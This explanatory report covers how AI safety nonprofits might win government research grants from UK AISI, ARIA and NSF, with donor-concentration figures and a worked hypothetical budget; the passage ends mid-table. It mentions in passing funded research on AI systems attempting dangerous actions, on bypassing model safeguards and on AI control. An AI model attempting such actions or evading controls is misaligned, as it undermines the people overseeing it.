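# Government research grants as a revenue source for AI safety nonprofits

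## What a government research grant is, and why AI safety nonprofits seek one

A government research grant is public money that an agency gives to an organization for a stated research project. The money comes with conditions, but the agency does not receive goods or services in return. AI safety nonprofits are charities and independent institutes that study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Universities get much of their research income from government grants, but these nonprofits have received very little and rely mostly on gifts from a small number of wealthy donors. Governments in the UK, the US and the EU now fund AI safety research, so public grants are an obvious place to look for a second source of income.

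### Grants, gifts and contracts

Foundations also call their awards "grants", but legally these are usually gifts. A foundation may name a purpose or ask for a yearly report, and it can drop either condition at will. An official who runs a government grant scheme usually cannot drop its conditions, because statute and regulation set them.

A contract is a government's purchase of defined work or deliverables. Under the US Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency uses a contract when it wants something for its own direct benefit or use, and a grant when it wants to support work that serves the public. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency's staff take a substantial part in the work. A contractor may charge a price that includes profit, while a grant recipient normally recovers only its costs.

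Some nonprofits have both kinds of income. METR, which tests whether the developers of advanced AI agents could lose control of them, lists the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) among its donors. It also earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable AI models. Contracts can restrict who owns the results and whether they can be published. FAR.AI, a Californian research nonprofit, says on its policy page *We are committed to transparency* that it may sign confidentiality agreements and assign intellectual property to the client when it does paid work, but that it has turned down contracts that limited its right to publish.

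The US government also uses other transaction agreements, which are neither grants nor standard procurement contracts and are exempt from many of the rules for both. Only agencies with specific authority from Congress can sign one. The agency and the recipient negotiate terms such as accounting and ownership of results, which a grant would mostly set in advance.

### Costs, restrictions and reserves

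A grant budget separates direct costs from indirect costs. Direct costs, such as researchers' pay, computing and travel, can be traced to one project. Indirect costs, or overhead, are the shared costs of rent, finance, legal advice and management. Funders usually repay overhead as a percentage of direct costs.

Which costs count as overhead depends on what the organization does. According to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit tax filings, FAR.AI spent $7.5 million on programs and $1.1 million on management in 2024, so management spending was about 14% of program spending. But FAR.AI counted nearly all of its $517,000 in rent as program spending, which is reasonable because one of its programs is a coworking space for other researchers. A nonprofit that used the same building only for its own staff would probably treat the rent as a shared cost, and that change alone would raise the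 ratio to 23%. Tax filings are therefore a poor guide to the overhead rate a nonprofit needs to recover.

A recipient may spend restricted money only on the purpose, or in the period, that the funder named. Reserves are unrestricted savings that can cover payroll in a bad month. The difference matters for judging how financially secure an organization is. FAR.AI ended 2024 with net assets of $22.5 million, equal to more than two and a half years of spending at that year's rate, but donors had restricted $14.8 million of them. The other $7.7 million would have covered between ten and eleven months. A government grant is almost entirely restricted, and because it repays costs without a margin, it adds almost nothing to reserves.

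### The stages of an award

Schemes differ in detail, but most awards pass through the same stages:

1. **Call.** The agency publishes the subject, the money available, the deadline and the rules on who may apply.
2. **Eligibility check.** The applicant checks its legal form, location and registrations against the rules. The agency repeats the check and can reject an application on these grounds before any scientist reads it.
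3. **Proposal.** The applicant submits a research plan and a budget. Some agencies ask for a short abstract first and invite full proposals from the best.
4. **Decision.** Reviewers score the proposals, and officials choose among them.
5. **Agreement.** The two sides sign terms covering the budget, dates, reporting duties and the funder's right to end the award. Until then the applicant has no claim on the money.
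6. **Spending.** The recipient does the work and keeps records of staff time and purchases.
7. **Claim.** The recipient asks for payment. Where the funder pays in arrears, the recipient has already spent its own money by this point.
8. **Report.** The recipient accounts for the research and the spending, usually at set intervals and again at the end.
9. **Audit.** An auditor tests the records. The funder can refuse costs that break the rules and demand money back, sometimes well after the project has ended.

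Spending, claims and reports repeat through the life of the award, so the later stages overlap.

Private donors can skip most of this. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Its typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A nonprofit used to that pace needs a good reason to go through nine stages for a government grant.

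### How much of the field one donor supports

AI safety nonprofits usually seek government grants because they depend on a single source of funding. In January 2025, the careers organization 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

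More recent figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund updated on November 1, 2026. Its figures are often best guesses based on public information. The shares below are calculated from its list of 13 funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 54% |
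| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 3% |
| Seven others | about $32M | about $138M | 7% |
| Total | about $566M | about $1,852M | |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Manifund's $409 million figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which would lower its share only to 69%. The 2026 share is less certain because it depends on $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI resilience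 grants by November 1. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. Some money also appears twice in the table because a few of the listed funders give to or through one another.

Some of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from donors other than Good Ventures. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, these donors supplied more than $200 million that year across all causes, out of a total that Manifund puts at over $1 billion. If its AI grants had the same mix, Good Ventures alone would account for about 58% of the listed 2025 money, close to the 80,000 Hours estimate. But the mix for AI is not public, and Moskovitz's money also reaches the field by other routes, including $29 million he is providing for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. A nonprofit with grants from both Coefficient Giving and that fund may therefore get much of its income from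 Moskovitz's fortune.

The dominant donor has itself asked for more funders. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organizations. Coefficient Giving estimates that it can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety spending. That figure comes from an appeal to donors, so it deserves some skepticism, but one would expect a gap of that kind when a single funder's constraints determine what goes unfunded.

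There is a decent case that private money will soon solve AI safety nonprofits' funding problem without government grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give tens of billions of dollars within several years, and names the shortage of people able to vet projects as the main obstacle. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI safety portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. On this view, a nonprofit would do better to approach more private donors than to learn the accounting rules for federal grants.

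Two things weaken the case. Much of the new money goes out in very large amounts: Redwood Research, Epoch AI and the new alignment organization Resolution together account for nearly $300 million of recent commitments, and a ten-person group cannot count on a similar share. The more serious problem is that some of the new money has ties to AI companies, which makes it awkward or off limits for organizations that assess those companies. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an earlier edition of the Manifund digest, noted that the OpenAI Foundation was the only big funder that had not been in the field for a long time. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. FAR.AI caps revenue from for-profit developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of its total. Groups like these have fewer options for a large second funder,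 and a government agency is one of them.

### How much public money the nonprofits receive

Most US tax-exempt organizations file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. Its revenue section has a line for government grants, separate from other contributions. Organizations report payment for services, including work under a government contract, as program service revenue.

FAR.AI's 2024 tax return shows no government grants. Of the organization's $24.3 million in revenue, $23.3 million came from contributions, and the entry for "all other contributions," which excludes government grants, equals that total. FAR.AI also earned $429,000 from services. Some of that may have come from public bodies, since the return mentions partnerships with government-led AI security initiatives, but even if all of it did, the public share of revenue would be under 2%. *FAR.AI Secures Over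 $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), which covers commitments made during 2025, lists five principal supporters, none of them a government agency.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI policy and makes its own grants, also received no identifiable public money in 2024. Its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* list $21.1 million from donors and $0.1 million in dividends and interest as its only revenue. Donor income can vary widely from year to year, and the same accounts list $4.9 million for 2023.

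METR has received government funding, but the share of its revenue that came from government is unknown. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's 2024 tax return, shows revenue of $13.6 million, 99.7% of it from contributions and none from program services. The summary does not separate government grants from other contributions, and METR does not publish the amount of UK AISI's support.

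Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* draws on tax filings that record $13.0 million in grants to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $9.2 million of that, or 71%, which shows how heavily a nonprofit can depend on one donor. The data cover only private funders because government agencies do not file Form 990, so they don't show whether the center also received government grants.

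Four American organizations are a small sample, and British or German institutes might differ. The returns also stop at 2024, before several of the public schemes now open to these groups made their first awards. Given those limits, the best reading is that the two organizations with clear accounts received little or no government grant money, and that private donors covered nearly all of the costs.

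### A hypothetical nonprofit

The value of an award depends on the recipient's finances. The calculations from here on use the following invented nonprofit, which is small but established.

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Staff | 10 |
| Yearly spending | $2,000,000 |
| Direct costs | $1,500,000 |
| Shared (indirect) costs | $500,000 |
| True overhead rate | 33% ($500,000 ÷ $1,500,000) |
| Reserve | $500,000, or three months of spending |
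| Award under consideration | One year, paying $600,000 of direct costs |

The award would pay for 40% of the nonprofit's present direct costs. At the true overhead rate, work of that size also uses $200,000 of rent, management and other shared services, so its full cost is $800,000. The funder's overhead rules determine how much of the $200,000 the grant reimburses, and donors or the reserve have to cover the rest.

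In return for that cost, the nonprofit becomes more financially secure. Suppose one donor supplies 70% of its income, or $1.4 million a year, which is about Good Ventures' share of the Center for AI Safety's recorded grants. If that donor left, the nonprofit would be short by about $117,000 a month, and its reserve would cover the shortfall for a little over four months. If the government award were already funding $600,000 a year of the work that the donor used to pay for, the shortfall would be about $67,000 a month. The same reserve would then last seven and a half months, provided that the government kept paying on time.

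## UK grants: the AI Security Institute and ARIA

Two British agencies fund the kind of research AI safety nonprofits do. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced AI models and has run three grant programs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund high-risk research, supports mathematical approaches to AI safety.

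The table compares their awards with the hypothetical nonprofit's project, which costs $800,000 including overhead. The exchange rate is $1.34 to the pound.

| Program | Awards announced | Top of the standard range | Share of the $800,000 project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK AISI) | 20 | £200,000 ($268,000) | about a third |
| Challenge Fund (UK AISI) | no figure | £200,000 ($268,000) | about a third |
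| Alignment Project (UK AISI and partners) | 60 | £1,000,000 ($1,340,000) | all of it |
| Opportunity seeds (ARIA) | 15 | £500,000 ($670,000) | 84% |

### The two smaller programs

UK AISI announced its first program, the Systemic Safety Grants, at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. The grants pay for research on protecting hospitals, courts, financial markets and other institutions as they adopt AI. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the 20 winning projects received up to £200,000 each for about a year of work, or at most £4 million in total. Two parts of UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, led the scientific review, and UK AISI made the final selection.

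University researchers lead 17 of the 20 projects. The other three leads are the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the health technology company Newtons Tree, and the workplace safety regulator's research center. The Turing Institute is a charity, but hardly the kind of donor-funded group this report covers. No independent nonprofit specializing in AI safety leads a project.

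This is partly because few AI safety nonprofits study AI in judicial decisions or synthetic data for self-driving cars, the topics of two of the awards. But an Oxford team won a grant to test the safety of AI agents that operate computers, and a researcher at King's College London won one to evaluate how groups of agents cooperate. Several nonprofits could have proposed similar work. Nonprofits were among the more than 300 applicants, but UK AISI does not say how many, so it is hard to tell whether many applied and were rejected or few applied.

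The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, was closer to the nonprofits' usual work. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, misuse, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply. The mid-2025 version of UK AISI's *Grants* page gives no total budget and predates any list of winners.

The Challenge Fund required applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". On a strict reading, an award could not take over work that the hypothetical nonprofit's main donor already pays for, though the earlier calculation assumed it would. If the nonprofit won the maximum of $268,000 and spent it all on new work, the donor's share of its income would fall from 70% to 62%. But if the donor left, the nonprofit would still be short by $117,000 a month on its existing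 work.

In practice, the condition is probably looser. Most research groups have a next project they can't yet afford, and a nonprofit can propose it to the government instead of asking its donor for more money. This slows the growth of its dependence on the donor but doesn't reduce its existing dependence.

### The Alignment Project

The third program is a much larger fund for alignment research, which studies how to build AI systems that follow human intent and remain under human control. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official grant notice, describes a £15 million fund that opened on July 30, 2025, with awards of £50,000 to £1 million and larger awards possible. The government sought ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and ways to design systems that do not attempt them. Organizations registered as nonprofits in their own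 countries could apply, including American charities.

Companies could also apply, but they might receive venture capital in exchange for shares, while nonprofits and universities received grants. Some of the support came as cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, which Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) puts at £5 million. Credits are useful to a group with large computing bills, but the group can't use them to pay salaries or build a reserve.

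In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first 60 awards and said new partners had raised the fund to £27 million. That is an average of £450,000 (about $600,000) per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the projects came from eight countries.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* features one nonprofit, LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. It describes LawZero's project, Scientist AI, as a system with two main parts. The first tracks where web data comes from and how reliable it is, which should help a model tell fact from opinion. The second pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. These two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency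 as possible.

Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, as does Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research. An award to an adviser's organization raises questions about favoritism. UK AISI says the advisers guide the program's direction and research focus. A separate assessment panel reviewed the full proposals, a selection board made the decisions, and staff were supposed to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. These are reasonable safeguards, although the guidance for applicants does not name the selection board's members.

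LawZero appears to be an exception. The announcement's other two examples are a Yale and MIT team applying the economics of incentives to AI control, and a Stanford team trying to make the training of AI models more predictable. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects, all led by researchers at the University of Toronto or the University of Alberta. The ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced another award. Of these eight projects, universities lead six, a research institute leads one and an independent AI safety nonprofit leads one. Eight projects are too few to estimate the split among all 60, especially since press offices tend to pick unusual projects or famous names.

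### What an award covers, and on what terms

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, gives the most detailed account of the terms. The program pays 100% of eligible costs. Eligible direct costs include pay for project staff, computing, software licenses, materials and travel. Overhead that supports the project is also eligible, and applicants can choose among three ways to calculate it.

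The program does not pay for staff training, for equipment that the recipient would mainly use after the project ends, or for anything unrelated to the project's aims, which presumably includes fundraising. A nonprofit therefore still needs some donor money to cover the costs of staying in business, but much less than it would under a grant that pays no overhead. The hypothetical nonprofit's whole $800,000 project comes to about £597,000, well under the £1 million ceiling.

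Project length is a bigger problem. UK AISI recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly, and generally six to 24 months for the Alignment Project. A six-month award protects a nonprofit only if the nonprofit loses other funding early in the award. Suppose the hypothetical nonprofit receives $50,000 a month for six months toward work that its main donor used to fund. If the donor leaves on the first day, the $500,000 reserve lasts almost seven months, nearly as long as it would with a one-year award. If the donor leaves halfway through, the reserve lasts about five and a half months.

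Short awards also make hiring harder. UK AISI lets applicants build recruitment time into their plans, but few good researchers will take a job that ends after six months, so the money is easiest to use for existing staff. The recommendation is not a strict limit, however. The ELLIS Institute says its grant from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology will fully support five researchers for two years. A nonprofit that needs the money mainly for stability should ask for something similar.

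The funding agreement is typically not negotiable, so it makes sense to check for unacceptable terms before spending weeks on a full proposal.

The intellectual property clause is the one most likely to cause trouble. The recipient owns what it develops with the grant, but the Alignment Project gets a worldwide, royalty-free license to use and sublicense it. This matters little to a group that publishes its papers and code anyway. It could be serious for a group that builds private tests for AI models, because a test loses much of its value once developers can train on it. The coalition behind the program includes AI developers, and UK AISI's summary includes no limit on who may receive a sublicense. The full agreement may be narrower, so a group that builds private tests should check it before applying.

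Publication rules vary by funder and project, and UK AISI decides any restrictions case by case. Most nonprofits should find that acceptable, but FAR.AI and others that refuse limits on publication would want UK AISI's decision in writing.

UK subsidy law may treat a nonprofit that sells services as an "enterprise", which can become ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain small subsidies within three fiscal years. The limit generally does not apply to nonprofits, but one with a large paid testing business may need to check whether it does.

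### Where the money comes from

A grant from the Alignment Project is not purely government money. Its website lists 16 organizations in the coalition:

- **Public bodies:** UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.
- **Philanthropic, investment and research organizations:** Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

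The Canadian partners have a small part. CIFAR, a research charity that gets much of its support from Canadian governments, runs the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR committed $1 million, and each of its four projects receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The Australian institute joined in February 2026, but neither UK AISI nor the British government gave a figure for the Australian contribution.

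OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is 21% of the £27 million. The government's share is therefore at most 79%, and probably lower, because the other companies and philanthropies also contributed.

For a nonprofit that wants a government grant because it is worried about losing Coefficient Giving's support, the Alignment Project is a real second source. Coefficient Giving is not in the coalition, although it could support the program indirectly through one of the member funds. UK AISI runs the selection and would still pay a grant it had already signed if Good Ventures changed its priorities.

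The two sources can also fund the same work. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on training methods meant to make AI models safer, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. The Alignment Project allows co-funding if the applicant declares it. This helps a nonprofit because the project can continue in some form if one funder leaves.

A nonprofit that refuses money from AI companies, as METR does, would have to know whose money was in its award. The source is sometimes clear. The ELLIS Institute names the British government as its funder, and CIFAR pays for the Canadian projects. Applicants sign an agreement with the "funder(s)" of their project, so the nonprofit may be able to ask for an award that contains only government money.

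A nonprofit that caps revenue from AI developers, rather than banning it, may be able to accept an award from the coalition. Suppose the coalition's money were completely pooled, and the hypothetical nonprofit had FAR.AI's 10% limit. OpenAI's 21% share of an $800,000 award would be about $166,000, or 8% of a $2 million income. That is within the limit, but contributions from Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon could push the total over it.

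OpenAI says its grant does not influence the selection process and only lets UK AISI fund more projects that it had already vetted. The timing supports this, since applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI's announcement. The £5.6 million would pay for about 12 average projects. A recipient might still hesitate to criticize a company whose money might support its next award. No evidence here shows that this has happened, but an organization that evaluates OpenAI's models should at least decide in advance how it would respond to that pressure.

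The program is also small compared with private funding. The Alignment Project's entire first round of £27 million is worth about $36 million. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a single award to Resolution, the new alignment nonprofit, that guarantees three times as much, $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

### The second round

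UK AISI planned another round of the program. Its February 2026 announcement and the government's press release both said that applications would open that summer. In March, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected date.

By August the plan had changed. The program's home page, *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed and that UK AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute still expected to run further "academic grant programs" and told readers to watch its grants page.

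The notice gives no reason. Some of the people behind the program have moved on. *Resolution fka Sequent* names Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and two members of its alignment team among Resolution's founders, and says that the team ran the Alignment Project. The notice does not mention their move, and the timing alone is weak evidence that it led to the missing round.

The word "academic" may matter more to nonprofits than the reason for the change. UK AISI might be using it loosely to mean any research grant, since the Alignment Project was open to charities and companies. If only universities can apply, independent nonprofits would need a university partner or would be ineligible. The old eligibility rules may not apply to the next call, so nonprofits should check the new ones.

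UK AISI has plenty of political support. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would invest another £120 million in the institute, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. But UK AISI also has to pay for its own researchers and testing of new models, so a larger budget does not necessarily mean more money for outside groups.

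Nonprofits should budget for each award as a one-off, because a funder may not hold the next round even after firmly announcing it in public. A group that won a one-year grant in February 2026 and expected to apply again that summer would have had to find another way to pay its researchers from early 2027.

### ARIA

ARIA's main AI safety program is Safeguarded AI, which it launched in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The program is based on the idea that a mathematical model of the world, combined with proofs about how an AI system will behave in it, could give much stronger assurance than testing can. ARIA's *Funded projects* page for the program describes teams working on category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification) and the use of AI in society.

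Safeguarded AI began in an ARIA research area called Mathematics for Safe AI. By September 2026, ARIA listed it under Trust Everything, Everywhere, next to a program called Scaling Trust. Safeguarded AI's description still centers on mathematics and verification, so its subject seems largely unchanged. Applicants are still better off working from the current call, because a proposal written for the old research area may no longer fit.

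Independent AI safety groups have done well in a smaller ARIA scheme, the opportunity seeds. These are awards of up to £500,000 for research that falls outside ARIA's main programs. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 of them, worth at most £7.5 million in total. Five went wholly or partly to independent AI safety groups:

- **Timaeus** is applying singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to the safety of AI agents.
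- **CORAL** is pursuing a research agenda that uses learning theory to study alignment.
- **Dovetail Research** has an award under its own name.
- **Meridian** is studying human inductive bias, the assumptions that people bring to learning.
- **Redwood Research** shares an award with Theorem, a company that works on software verification.

Universities alone hold only four of the 15. The rest went to companies, individual researchers and mixed teams. By contrast, independent AI safety groups led none of the 20 Systemic Safety Grants projects. The subject probably accounts for much of the difference. Small independent groups specialize in theoretical alignment research, while universities have far more people who study hospitals or telecom networks. A nonprofit should therefore check who won a scheme's previous awards before applying, since formal eligibility is a poor guide to its chances.

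The maximum seed grant would pay for a third of the hypothetical nonprofit's yearly spending if it used the money within one year. But a seed grant does not guarantee a diverse set of donors later. Resolution, whose founding team came mostly from Timaeus, started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder.

ARIA also had more open calls than UK AISI in the autumn of 2026. It accepted seed applications on a rolling basis, according to its seed page, so groups didn't have to wait for a yearly round. In October, ARIA's *Funded projects* page for Scaling Trust listed both that program and Safeguarded AI as open for funding. A nonprofit with a suitable mathematical or security project could try ARIA first and apply to UK AISI when a new call appeared. But both agencies depend on the British government's budget, so grants from both would protect the nonprofit less than grants from two different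 countries.

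## US civilian science agencies: NSF and NIST

Two US civilian agencies work on subjects close to AI safety. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research, mostly at universities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and technical standards, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI. NSF has far more grant money than NIST but directs little of it to safety. NIST works on problems that AI safety nonprofits know well, but mostly offers them unpaid collaboration.

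### NSF's spending on AI safety

NSF's most direct attempt to fund the field was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million program it opened in 2023 with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The program funded research on how to show that machine learning systems will behave safely, including in conditions their designers did not foresee. NSF announced the first $10.9 million of awards to university teams that November. Several of the projects were about robots and other control systems rather than language models.

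Open Philanthropy supplied part of the budget for these awards, so a nonprofit that won one would still have relied partly on its usual donor. The nonprofit accounts discussed earlier also show little sign of NSF money. For a small group, a subaward from a university that already holds NSF grants is probably more realistic than leading a proposal.

NSF still spends more than $700 million a year on AI, according to its *Super Intelligence* page. The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was worth less than 2% of that amount. The page's main headings are research institutes, a pilot program for shared computing, and workforce training, none of which is specifically about safety. A safety project therefore usually has to compete in a general computing or security program, against proposals unrelated to the risks of advanced AI.

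The page's title follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NSF is still updating its pages, and this page's link for finding "SI" funding searches for "artificial intelligence", so applicants should search for both terms.

AI Forge, a newer program, looks much closer to the nonprofits' work. NSF governs it jointly with DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, and CAISI is a third partner. According to Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, the program covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack, with projects of $750,000 to $3 million. The hypothetical nonprofit's $800,000 project would fall just inside that range. As of June 2026, however, the agencies had only issued a request for information, which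 does not commit them to fund anything, and they had not named the nonprofit that would administer the program.

NSF's overall budget has held up better than many scientists feared. Congress gave the agency about $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, more than twice the $3.9 billion the administration had requested. But NSF had already canceled many existing grants in 2025. The agency's largest new commitment to independent research organizations depends on what Congress provides for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, and for later years.

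### How X-Labs works

NSF X-Labs funds full-time research teams outside traditional universities and companies. NSF previewed the program in December 2025 under the name Tech Labs (NSF, 2025). The American Institute of Physics report *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* described plans for awards of $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years, and named AI as a possible topic. The idea resembled a proposal by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for 25 independent labs that would use AI for science.

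In May 2026, NSF launched the program under its present name and announced $1.5 billion for it over the next decade. NSF expects to pay each lab at most $50 million a year. At that rate, $1.5 billion would support only three labs for the full ten years, although NSF could fund more by giving each lab less or ending some labs' funding early.

X-Labs awards are other transaction agreements, not grants. As AIP reported, this frees them from the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules that apply to ordinary NSF awards. Any US organization can apply, but the work must take place in the United States. The NSF solicitation sets out the following steps:

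1. The team submits a written proposal of up to eight pages. NSF gives roughly equal weight to the team and to its "Mission", meaning the technology it wants to build and the research problems it wants to solve.
2. NSF invites the strongest applicants to give an oral presentation, with a budget and a list of milestones. Reviewers at this stage ignore the written proposal, so the team has to make its whole case again.
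3. The winners enter Phase 0, which lasts nine to 12 months and pays up to $1.5 million. They refine the research plan and work out how the lab will govern itself.
4. NSF decides which Phase 0 teams can continue. Each submits a small, a medium and a large budget, so that officials can see what extra money would buy.
5. Phase 1 lasts about two to three years and pays up to $50 million a year.
6. Teams that do well can move to Phase 2, which has no fixed length. NSF may add a Phase 3 in some cases.

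Even an established team cannot skip Phase 0. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz (*A New Model for Science Funding*, 2026) that a team should use Phase 0 to make some technical progress and work out what its lab should look like. He described the standard of evidence as "Take us from disbelief to doubt," a phrase he borrowed from DARPA.

The awards are very large for an AI safety nonprofit. The maximum Phase 0 award, spent over nine months, equals the hypothetical nonprofit's entire spending for that period, so taking it would double the organization's size. The maximum Phase 1 award is 25 times its yearly budget. Teams can ask for less, and NSF tells them to consider whether they are ready for the money. But NSF is probably not looking for a ten-person group that wants to stay that size.

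### Payment by milestone

NSF pays an X-Lab only after the lab completes and documents an agreed milestone and NSF accepts the result. In Phase 0, teams should schedule these payments quarterly. Some milestones are administrative, such as plans for data, intellectual property, security and governance, and a competent team can be fairly sure of completing them.

In Phase 1, NSF pays a lab regularly for quarterly reports and meetings, but does not intend these payments to cover all the salaries and operations of a larger lab. Most of the money depends on measurable technical progress. NSF expects even good teams to miss some of their riskier targets, and those teams can still be competitive for Phase 2. Teams can also ask to renegotiate milestones as the technology changes.

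This arrangement transfers some of the research risk to the lab. Under a cost-based grant, a researcher whose approach fails still gets paid if the spending followed the rules, but an X-Lab that misses a technical milestone doesn't receive the payment for it, even though it has paid the same salaries. Alignment research fits this model badly where nobody yet knows how to measure success. A team building software to verify programs could more easily write a test that NSF could check.

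Suppose the hypothetical nonprofit won the full $1.5 million for nine months, paid in three equal installments. It would have to spend about $500,000, its entire reserve, before the first payment. It could not safely take the maximum on its own, but it could hire more slowly at the start, ask for a smaller award, or find a donor to advance the money.

### The autonomy test

NSF also requires each lab to be independent of any parent institution by the start of Phase 1. Under its "Autonomy Factor Test", an X-Lab must:

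- make research, partnership and organizational decisions in days rather than weeks, independently of another organization;
- allocate and spend its money without a parent's approval;
- control its research direction and its agreements with partners;
- own the intellectual property it produces and control the licensing;
- control hiring, salaries and contracts;
- keep any leadership board independent and separate from a parent's board.

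An independent nonprofit with its own board and payroll should pass this test easily. The test concerns parent institutions, not donors, so heavy dependence on Coefficient Giving should not count against it. A group with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds its money and employs its staff, could have more trouble if the sponsor must approve its spending and contracts. NSF allows a host organization to hold the Phase 0 award, which would give such a group about nine months to set up on its own.

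Universities face a harder adjustment because they normally own their researchers' inventions and control hiring. They also have to choose among their own teams, since an organization can lead only two proposals per topic. A small nonprofit with one good idea can skip this internal selection. University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* page lists an internal application date of October 19, 2026, for a topic with an NSF deadline of January 7, 2027.

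Ownership of intellectual property is another attraction, particularly compared with the UK's Alignment Project, which takes a broad license. But NSF wants each lab to plan how it will spread and commercialize its technology and strengthen US competitiveness. A nonprofit that builds confidential tests for dangerous capabilities would have to explain how keeping them confidential fits such a plan.

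Key personnel are also subject to nationality limits, and the lab's leaders must work for it full-time from the start of Phase 1 unless NSF agrees otherwise. The full-time requirement would be awkward for a nonprofit's executive director who also runs other programs, and it might lead the nonprofit to create a separate lab.

### Whether AI safety work fits

The structure of X-Labs suits independent AI safety groups better than that of almost any other US program, but its subject matter is a problem. NSF wants new "platform technologies", tools on which many later advances can build, such as the internet and methods for reading DNA. Papers and datasets, which are much of what AI safety nonprofits produce, are not enough. NSF also excludes projects that mainly build testbeds, which could rule out some work on evaluating AI models, and projects whose only remaining challenges are non-technical,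 which rules out most policy research.

NSF will not fund technologies that already attract substantial industry or venture capital investment. Although this rule could exclude nearly everything to do with advanced AI, NSF seems to interpret it less broadly, because it chose AI for robots and other physical systems as a topic while acknowledging that industry investment there was accelerating. An applicant could reasonably argue that companies spend heavily on making models more capable and much less on work such as proving what a model will do. The argument is weaker for safety methods that the leading developers already fund.

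The topic list is a firmer barrier, because every proposal must fit a topic NSF has opened. The NSF program page now lists five.

| Topic | Call released | Room for AI safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging | May 2026 | Very little |
| Quantum Systems: Interconnects and Integrated Photonics | May 2026 | None |
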